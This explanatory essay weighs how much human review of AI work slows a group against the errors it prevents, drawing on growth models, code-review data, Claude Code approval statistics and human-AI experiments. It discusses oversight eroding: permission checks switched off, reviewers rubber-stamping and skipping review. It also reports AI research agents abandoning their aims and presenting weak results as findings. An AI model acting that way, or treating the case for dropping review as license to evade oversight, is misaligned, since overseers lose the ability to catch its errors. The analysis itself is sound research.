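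Binder's result suggests that delays slow growth more than higher costs do. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth rate. Construction lags affect it more noticeably, though the economy still doubles in well under two years when he includes them. If people had to approve each factory before construction began, their review would add to those lags. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder's headline figure of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. How much this reassures the Reviewing group depends on whether the regulations raise production costs or delay production.

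He also remarks that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This agrees with the single-delay formula, which gives the slower side 2^(−2), or a quarter, of its rival's production. A two-year review delay would be disastrous in Binder's economy, though a two-week delay would be hard to notice.

Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

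### Weak links

The case against such fast growth starts from work that machines cannot speed up. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a long list of essential tasks. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarce tasks, which the paper calls weak links, limit it.

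Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and the output of every other task stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Jones and Tonetti set *σ* to 0.3 and suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. This gives a one-time rise in output of about 18%. The result depends heavily on *σ*. Output rises by 50% if *σ* is 0.5, and more than triples if it is 0.75.

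The same paper also simulates growth over time, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The best-known sceptical model therefore allows for explosive growth, and differs from less sceptical models mainly in when it would come and how many tasks machines must take over first.

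The calculation rests on a measurement that the two economists call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research how much work firms had automated each year, and from the answers they estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half the pace in ChatGPT's answers, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points. They also warn that the paper is preliminary and its numbers may change.

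Other economists expect even less from AI in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Binder complains that economists who forecast small effects usually avoid the question of what AGI would do. He says one widely cited analysis essentially assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years.

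*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to weak links. AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years, while Jones and Tonetti's model implies output only about 4% higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, says his fastest scenario has 13% growth in 2040, more than in the March version of the paper. The reply predicts at least 30%, mainly because it argues that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

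Binder answers the weak-links argument by having replaced workers move to the tasks that remain. If machines can do nineteen tasks out of twenty, the workers they replace can all do the twentieth, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. He thinks someone will probably have automated the last task by then. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of about 3.6 times for the same case, because it holds the output of the last 5% of tasks fixed, with no workers moving to them. Both sides accept that a task nobody can ever automate would eventually stop the explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth then falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their jobs.

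Whether any physical task is like that is an open question. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formally models how physical bottlenecks could keep people employed, but it assumes those bottlenecks exist. In the model, people keep some jobs when computing power is limited because automating them is too expensive. If computing power were unlimited, they would keep jobs only if at least one essential physical task had an infinite automation cost. Robots that fold laundry are some evidence that no such task exists, though folding laundry is much simpler than rewiring an old house.

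Some models still allow explosive growth despite weak links. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. This happens because data improves the tasks machines already do, helps machines take over new ones and doesn't wear out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a similar finding by Davidson and colleagues, whose model allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. An older, simpler growth model is much more sensitive to returns. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that growth in that model stays finite with even slightly diminishing returns and runs away with slightly increasing ones.

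The arguments about raw materials look weaker. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a large rise in mineral prices would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Davidson and Hadshar add that people have always found ways around shortages, and that capable machines don't need rare materials, since the human body is mostly carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. They expect energy to set the final limit.

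### Review as a weak link

Approval is a weak link that the Reviewing group keeps by choice. How far it puts the group behind depends on how many other human tasks remain. If approval is the only one left, it sets the group's pace, and the Delegating group has no such limit. If plenty of others remain, both groups spend most of their time waiting for people anyway, and a week of review adds little to a long cycle. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that however fast computers invert matrices, people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If that stays true, even the Delegating group will often have to wait for its own people.

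Binder's reply about moving workers also partly applies to review. People who have lost their jobs could become reviewers, and enough of them would clear any queue, but they wouldn't shorten the fixed wait in each cycle.

The fixed wait would probably start to hurt first in AI research. Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, to begin earlier and move faster than an industrial one. They note that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it is trained, while millions of robots would take years to build. Training a new system now takes months. If a developer spends a week reviewing the results of each three-month training run, and can't start the next run until the review is done, it grows at 93% of the rate of a rival that doesn't wait. By the time the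 rival has doubled ten times, the developer's share has fallen from 50% to 38%.

Human work could also slow the Delegating group's research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort at least doubles both AI's efficiency and its capability. Greater efficiency supplies more automated researchers, and greater capability lets AI take over research tasks that people still do. If only efficiency improves, people become the limiting factor and growth slows. A developer in that position would already be waiting for its own staff, so adding a review would set it back less.

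### Where review time starts to matter

The growth estimates can all go into the formula for a single delay. With equal groups and one month of review, they give:

| Growth assumption | Doubling time | Reviewing group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue, 2075 | 28 years | 49.95% |
| World economy in 2026 | 23 years | 49.94% |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers, 2040 | 7.6 years | 49.8% |
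| *GATE*, default run for 2027 | 3.3 years | 49.6% |
| Coefficient Giving's threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 49.5% |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 49.1% |
| Binder, all output reinvested | 1 year | 48.6% |
| Davidson and Hadshar, doubling in a week | 1 week | 4.7% |

(Binder counts physical output, while the growth rates in the upper rows are for GDP, so the comparison is rough. Davidson and Hadshar's upper limit is "days or weeks", and one week is simply a convenient value in that range.)

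Even at growth rates that most economists consider absurd, a single month of review does little harm. One such delay sets a group back more than a few percentage points only when the doubling time is a few months or less. Repeated waits on the critical path are a greater danger to a careful group, because they can ruin it at any growth rate if they are long compared with the machines' own work. Faster growth brings the loss sooner, and the automation behind it also shortens the machines' work, so the same review takes up a larger part of each cycle.

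Acceleration is the other danger, because a delay that has little effect at first can have a large one later. Suppose resources double yearly at first and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range. The doubling time falls to about three weeks in a little over five and a half years. A group that waits one week at the start, and never again, initially loses 0.3 percentage points. By the time resources double every three weeks, the loss has grown to about 5 points, unless trade or copying has let the group catch up.

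## How much time human review takes in AI-assisted work

How much review handicaps a group depends on how long people take compared with the machines, and both are easiest to measure in software. Programmers who share a codebase normally propose each change in a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change is merged. AI now writes many of these requests. A pull request awaiting approval is much like the Reviewing group's proposal to buy a power station, except that the hosting platform records when it was opened, reviewed and merged.

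### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 and that the rest of the doubling came from changes across the company.

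| Measure | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Total pull requests | 100 (index) | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers | 100 (index) | 150 |
| Requests per reviewer | 100 (index) | 200 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

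The reviewers did not get much faster at careful reading. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. People commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number of pull requests with human comments therefore rose by two-thirds, while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer commented on only slightly more than before. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment.

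If the company had required comments on the same 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had managed no more than they did, their 65 commented reviews would have covered about 167 pull requests. By this rough calculation, total output would have grown 1.7 times instead of 3.1, and a rival with the same AI and looser rules would have merged nearly twice as many changes. Hiring or reassigning reviewers could have eased this limit on throughput.

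He and colleagues also found delays when they compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those written with AI took about 15% longer to get a first human review and then about 20% longer to merge. Authors did not have to revise them more often, so the extra time probably went into reading and discussion.

The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment once took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. It includes time spent writing the code, so it overstates the review delay. Across all the company's pull requests, the slowest tenth got faster again in 2026, but only because more pull requests skipped careful review.

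Even if a group's resources double every year, a single three-day wait sets it back by only about a seventh of a percentage point. Repeated waits could set it back further, but timestamps don't show how often each piece of work depended on the one before it.

The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for a typical firm. Because they followed only one firm, they can't tell whether a competitor that reviewed more carefully lost customers to it.

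### Reviews that never happen

In open-source software, people often don't review AI-generated code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review. Other AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest, and people who took part often steered an agent instead of assessing the code themselves.

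*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that requests made by a person working with AI closed faster than those made by people alone or by AI alone, and that most of them closed without an explicit review. This is compatible with the 20% slowdown at He and colleagues' company, which was measured on requests that people did review. AI-written work can be slow to review and still close quickly on average if most of it never waits for a reviewer.

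Findings differ on whether AI-written code goes through more revisions than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, but He and colleagues found no difference.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied people who build AI, using open-source projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests that showed no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than their author about 80% of the time, much as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, although the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. These developers probably had less review to begin with, since their rate was only about 50% in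 early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written requests.

The developers who produce the most with AI therefore seem to be the least willing to have people check their work. This is consistent with human review limiting throughput, since developers have good reason to skip review if reviewers can't keep up. But it doesn't show how much output they would have lost by having everything reviewed, and they may also be skipping review mainly on small changes that never needed it.

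### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code written with AI ends up in finished products. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because so many developers were privately using AI by the time of the study that few clean comparisons remained.

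They measured the effect at each stage of production. With all the AI tools in use, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Pull requests rose to 2.5 times their earlier number, projects per developer to 1.5 times, and releases to only 1.3 times.

Much of that loss happens before colleagues review the code, so their review cannot explain it. The gain in lines of code had already shrunk from 17-fold to 2.8-fold by the time developers committed the code. It shrinks again between pull requests and releases. Review may be one cause, but developers also have to test the product, polish it and decide whether it is worth publishing.

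The comparison between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases is also slightly unfair. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly, but the 180% includes them. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, which is the better figure to compare with the 30%.

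Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the weak-links argument, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. At that value, if the AI's contribution made up half the cost of a stage and human effort stayed the same, an unlimited supply of the AI's contribution would raise the stage's output by only 26%.

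A group that delegates fully to AI would avoid only part of this bottleneck if its people still had to test the software or work out what customers wanted. It would also need people to use the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use in the first three months after launch. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them, and skipping review would not fix either problem.

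The study measures quantities at each stage, so it can't separate the time people spend approving the AI's work from the time they spend on their own work. It also leaves out software that firms build for internal use, which might give rivals with better AI an advantage even if they release nothing.

### A journal with more papers to read

Academic journals cannot easily stop reviewing submissions, since that is largely why they exist. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *More Versus Better* that their own journal, *Organization Science*, received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. They used an AI-writing detector to check the abstracts of 6,957 submissions made since 2021, and found that papers with a lot of AI-generated text accounted for nearly all of the increase.

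Editors and reviewers are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues call the present system unsustainable. The editors reject many of the AI-written papers at a first screening, before reviewers see them. This limits the backlog, but the editors still have to do the screening. Gartenberg and colleagues also report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023, which overwhelmed its reviewers.

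The journal's problem is throughput, and workload figures don't measure how much longer authors now wait for a decision. Authors also can't gain an edge on each other by skipping the journal's review, since they all face the same one. They can, however, post preprints without peer review. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a study in which researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who didn't.

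### Stepping in and clicking yes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers used AI agents for tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful ones. The figure covers six months, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how the tasks went.

Intervening in a task is different from approving it. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed if the researchers had not intervened, so a Delegating group with the same agents could not have saved that time by leaving them alone. People had to intervene because of the limits of what the AI could do. Better agents would remove that need, and approval would become a larger share of the remaining human work.

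According to the same post, by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for each day of human labour. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but supervise could have spent only about nineteen minutes on each hour of agent work. They also had other work, since people still set the company's research priorities and chose which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

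Permission requests are a clearer example of review delay. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can stop to ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to think harder about plans than about single commands.

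A quarter of interactive sessions start with the agent's permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again before running certain kinds of commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

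The main problem with approval requests is delay, because the agent usually stops until it gets an answer. If an agent makes a hundred requests in a day and each takes five seconds to approve, the approvals take about eight minutes of the reviewer's time. But if the reviewer is doing other work and each request waits three minutes, the agent loses five hours.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each command, allows the safe ones and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. This is the closest published figure to a comparison between a Reviewing group and a Delegating group, since both sets of users have the same AI and differ mainly in whether they have to approve its commands. Taken at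 face value, it means that approving every command reduces a user's output by 20%.

There are good reasons not to take this comparison at face value. Anthropic sells the product, and its customers chose whether to use auto mode. In He and colleagues' study, early AI adopters had already been far more productive than their coworkers, and the same may be true of the customers who chose auto mode. Pull requests also don't compound as investments do, so 80% of the output need not mean 80% of the growth rate. The two sets of users weren't competing, either. Like the other studies, this one didn't track rival groups over time, so it can't show that the slower users lost influence to the faster ones.

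### Eleven days with one supervisor

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun shows how much a single person can get done by giving up on reading the code. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, because Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The original had 535,496 lines. He thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite it by hand. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it took eleven days. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

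He did most of his deliberating at the start. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, read over the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, so he had the instructions changed and restarted the run. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about twelve hours. Most of the remaining time went to getting the program to run and pass its tests.

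At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two other copies of Claude checked each piece of code for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the first copy's reasoning. Sumner watched the output for most of the eleven days. When he found a fault, he usually changed the process that had produced it and let the AI correct the code.

Reading everything would have removed most of the gain. The finished pull request added more than a million lines. Assuming a careful reviewer could read 500 lines an hour, one person would need 250 eight-hour days, or about a working year. Paying for 25 reviewers would cut that to ten working days, which is still longer than the rewrite took.

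Sumner could do without line-by-line human review because Bun already had a test suite with a million separate checks, which worked whatever language the program was written in, and the old version defined what the new one should do. Most decisions have no similar check. The Reviewing group, for example, has no earlier, correct purchase of a power station to compare with its AI's proposal. Nor did anyone review a second copy of the Bun rewrite line by line for comparison, so we can't tell from this case how many errors such a review would have caught.

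The work began on 4 May, and the first version of Claude Code to contain the new Bun came out on 17 June, about five weeks after the eleven days ended. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his copy of Claude Code on 19 July and found an unreleased version of Bun in it. The latest ordinary release of Bun still dated from 12 May. Further repairs and ordinary caution about a popular program could explain those five weeks without any formal review. If all five weeks had been review, the rewrite would still have reached its first users in under seven weeks instead of a year, but a rival who shipped on the eleventh day would have reached users four times as fast.

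## Whether review improves decisions enough to repay its delay

The losses calculated so far reflect only the time that review takes. But if review prevents a serious mistake, the Reviewing group can end up ahead of a rival that acted a week sooner. Whether the group loses influence therefore depends on how often its reviewers prevent losses and how large those losses would have been.

### The break-even rule

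Suppose review averts the loss of a fraction *L* of a group's resources in a proportion *p* of its decisions. Over *n* decisions, a group without review suffers about *pn* of these losses, which leave it with (1 − *L*)^(*pn*) of what it would otherwise have had. A group with review avoids them but waits for a time *d* before each decision. If resources double in a time *T* and every wait falls on the critical path, the waiting leaves it with 2^(−*nd*/*T*) of what it would otherwise have had. Review repays its delay if

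2^(−*nd*/*T*) > (1 − *L*)^(*pn*)

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by −*n* gives the break-even rule (an original calculation, like the formulas for lost shares):

−*p* ln(1 − *L*) > *d* ln 2 / *T*

If each mistake would have halved the group's resources, this simplifies to *p* > *d*/*T*. A week is about 1.9% of a year, so if resources double yearly, a one-week review is worthwhile if it prevents a halving in more than about 1.9% of decisions. Over a hundred decisions, the Reviewing group spends a hundred weeks waiting, in which its resources could have doubled 1.9 times. If its reviewers prevented two halvings, it ends up slightly ahead. If resources double monthly, a week is 23% of the doubling time, so reviewers would have to prevent a halving in almost a quarter of decisions.

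The next table shows how often a one-week review must avert a loss to repay its delay.

| Resources lost in each mistake | Doubling in 20 years | Doubling in a year | Doubling in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6% of decisions | Never repays | Never repays |
| 10% | 0.63% | 12.6% | Never repays |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1.9% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 0.58% | 6.9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 3.5% |

"Never repays" means that waiting loses more than the mistake would. A group that doubles every year grows by 1.3% in a week, so it shouldn't wait a week to avoid a 1% loss. If a mistake would destroy everything, the logarithm is infinite and the rule justifies any wait for any chance of preventing the mistake. That makes sense for a group that will face the same risk forever, since it would eventually be ruined, but it is a poor guide to a single decision.

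The rule describes a typical run of decisions, but some rivals will be luckier. Suppose 2% of decisions halve a group's resources unless someone reviews them. Over fifty decisions, a Delegating group can expect one halving, but it has a 36% chance of avoiding any. If it does, it finishes almost twice as large as the Reviewing group, which has spent fifty weeks waiting. Among ten Delegating groups whose mistakes are independent, at least one will almost certainly avoid a halving. For the Reviewing group to beat the average of many such rivals, *pL* must exceed 1 − 2^(−*d*/*T*). That raises the threshold for a halving from 1.9% to 2.6% of decisions with yearly doubling, and from 23% to 29% with monthly doubling.

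Reviewing its own decisions also can't protect a group from other groups' mistakes. If a Delegating group does something that damages everyone, the Reviewing group suffers too.

The proportion *p* is how often the AI is about to make the mistake, multiplied by how often reviewers catch it. If the AI would halve the group's resources in only 1% of decisions, and those resources double yearly, a week of review loses more than it saves, however good the reviewers are. If they catch half of those mistakes, the longest worthwhile review is 0.5% of a year, or just under two days. Reviewers can also spoil good proposals, and the group has to subtract that harm from whatever they save.

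### When the AI is the better judge

Much of the early evidence on what people add comes from experiments that compare a person working with an AI to each of them working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is close to what the Reviewing group does. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

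When people outperformed the AI, combining the two added 0.46 standard deviations to what people achieved alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss found both effects with the same design. In identifying birds, people got 81% right and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

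Those experiments used AI systems that are now several years old, and as AI improves, more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues were more hopeful about tasks that involve creating something, such as a report, because combining people with AI showed a small gain on them. That gain came from only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A later trial suggests that the gain disappears with strong models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes each. Some participants worked alone, and each of the others had access to one of thirteen language models. Experienced people from the same fields graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali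 also collected answers from the models alone.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' drafts by more than half a grade and lowered the strongest models' work to about the same level. Each year of AI progress cut the time they took by about 8%, but the quality of what they submitted stayed the same. They must have cared about quality, since many would have doubled their pay by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged.

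Merali concludes that the participants actively made good work worse. But they may also have asked the models vaguer questions than he did and received worse drafts, which would lower the grades even if their editing did no harm. They were also doing a task with a chatbot's help, whereas the Reviewing group's members receive a finished proposal. Still, if people edit an AI's purchase plan as these participants edited reports, the group will wait a week and end up with a worse plan.

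People may interfere less when they work with an AI that can do the task itself. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 participants made advertisements for a think tank, each with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent edited the text directly 62% less and delegated 17% more of the work. Their teams produced better text but worse images than the all-human teams, and more delegation was associated with better text but not better images. The experiment didn't compare the teams with an agent working alone, so it can't show whether the remaining human edits helped.

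### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Asking people can still be worthwhile in some cases even when it isn't on average. To find such cases, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. With each statement, they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates against known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

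In the first stage, 1,501 people judged thirty statements each. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI every time. But they did better than the AI in some cases and worse in others. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put it below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people. A second stage, with 2,000 new participants, confirmed this. Accuracy was 74.9% under that policy and 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's estimate shown to them. Showing people the AI's estimate for the doubtful cases made almost no difference, so the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

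Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm mainly to overconfidence. People gave the AI's estimate roughly the right weight but relied far too much on their own impressions. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. Professionals may err differently, since an earlier study found that radiologists distrusted the AI more than they overrated themselves.

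In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024, and didn't run the experiment again.

| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, in every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People, in every case, after seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
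| The AI when it is confident, people otherwise | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| *Share of cases that go to people under the last policy* | *45.5%* | *13.9%* |

Having people review everything raised accuracy by almost a percentage point with the older model, but would lower it by more than three points with the newer one. The best division of labour would beat the newer model alone by only 0.4 points (before rounding), down from 2.3 with the older one. Sol is also closer to perfect accuracy than it appears, because the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 supposed errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked by hand.

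A gain of 0.4 points may still be worth a wait, because people produce it by checking only 13.9% of the statements. That is two or three extra right answers for every hundred they check. Suppose, unrealistically, that each wrong answer halved a group's resources, which otherwise doubled every year. Each check would then justify a delay of more than a week. Reviewing every statement would not justify any delay, because it would add more wrong answers than it removed.

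### Reviewers who stop looking

People can catch an error only if they are paying attention, and they have less reason to pay attention when the AI is good. Agarwal and colleagues' participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. This did little damage to their overall accuracy and was partly sensible, since the AI was usually right when it was certain. But a group that relies on review to stop rare disasters needs people to check most carefully when a proposal seems fine.

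*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute, describes a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a researcher at Harvard, on how an AI's quality affects its users' attention. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. Some had an AI that was about 85% accurate and some had one that was about 75% accurate, and they knew which they had. The recruiters with the less accurate AI made better decisions. They spent longer on each application and learned where the AI went wrong, while those with the more accurate AI more often accepted its choice without checking, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

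Paying reviewers to stay attentive gets more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a simple version in which the final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it. The reviewer chooses how hard to check, and checking harder catches more errors but is more burdensome.

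Suppose carefully reading a proposal takes $20 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches every error, while skimming takes no effort and catches none. The employer can't tell whether the reviewer read carefully, so it pays a bonus whenever the outcome is good. If the AI errs in one proposal out of ten, careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $200. If the AI errs in one out of a thousand, the bonus has to be at least $20,000, and the employer pays it on nearly every proposal because nearly every outcome is good.

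Large stakes can justify even that. If an error would cost $100 million, an AI that errs once in a thousand proposals costs its owner an average of $100,000 per proposal, so a $20,000 bonus is worth paying. At one error in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to $10,000 per proposal, while the necessary bonus rises to $200,000. The employer would then do better to drop review and accept an occasional $100 million loss, even though careful reading is worth far more than the $20 of effort it takes.

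The paradox depends on how the employer pays reviewers. If the employer paid a bonus only for errors they caught, the average cost in this example would stay at $20 per proposal, however rare errors became. The employer would then need a reliable way to tell real catches from false alarms, which is hard when nobody finds out whether a refused proposal would have failed.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational employer may delay better AI, rely on the AI entirely or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to check its work. It also warns that requiring human review without changing how reviewers are paid creates an "illusion of control". A group that does this waits as long as one that reviews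 carefully but catches as few errors as one that delegates fully.

Reviewers' attention may also collapse suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check its output. In the model, an arbitrarily small difference in two workers' ability to verify output can lead one to check carefully and the other to behave quite differently. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how good the AI is, and that the effort they choose based on that judgment helps determine whether a better AI improves the joint result. A group that measured its reviewers' catch rate last year therefore can't assume the rate still holds after the AI has improved.

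Years of approving good proposals may weaken reviewers' skill as well as their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* sums this up as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events where review matters most. In terms of the break-even rule, reviewers become less likely to catch a mistake where the loss *L* is largest.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the agent's commands, but attentive users would do the same if only 3% of the commands were bad. To tell careful review from automatic approval, someone has to know which commands were bad.

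### Research that people rejected

People are still better at judging some work than the AI that produced it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing credits. The researchers who wrote the papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

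They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

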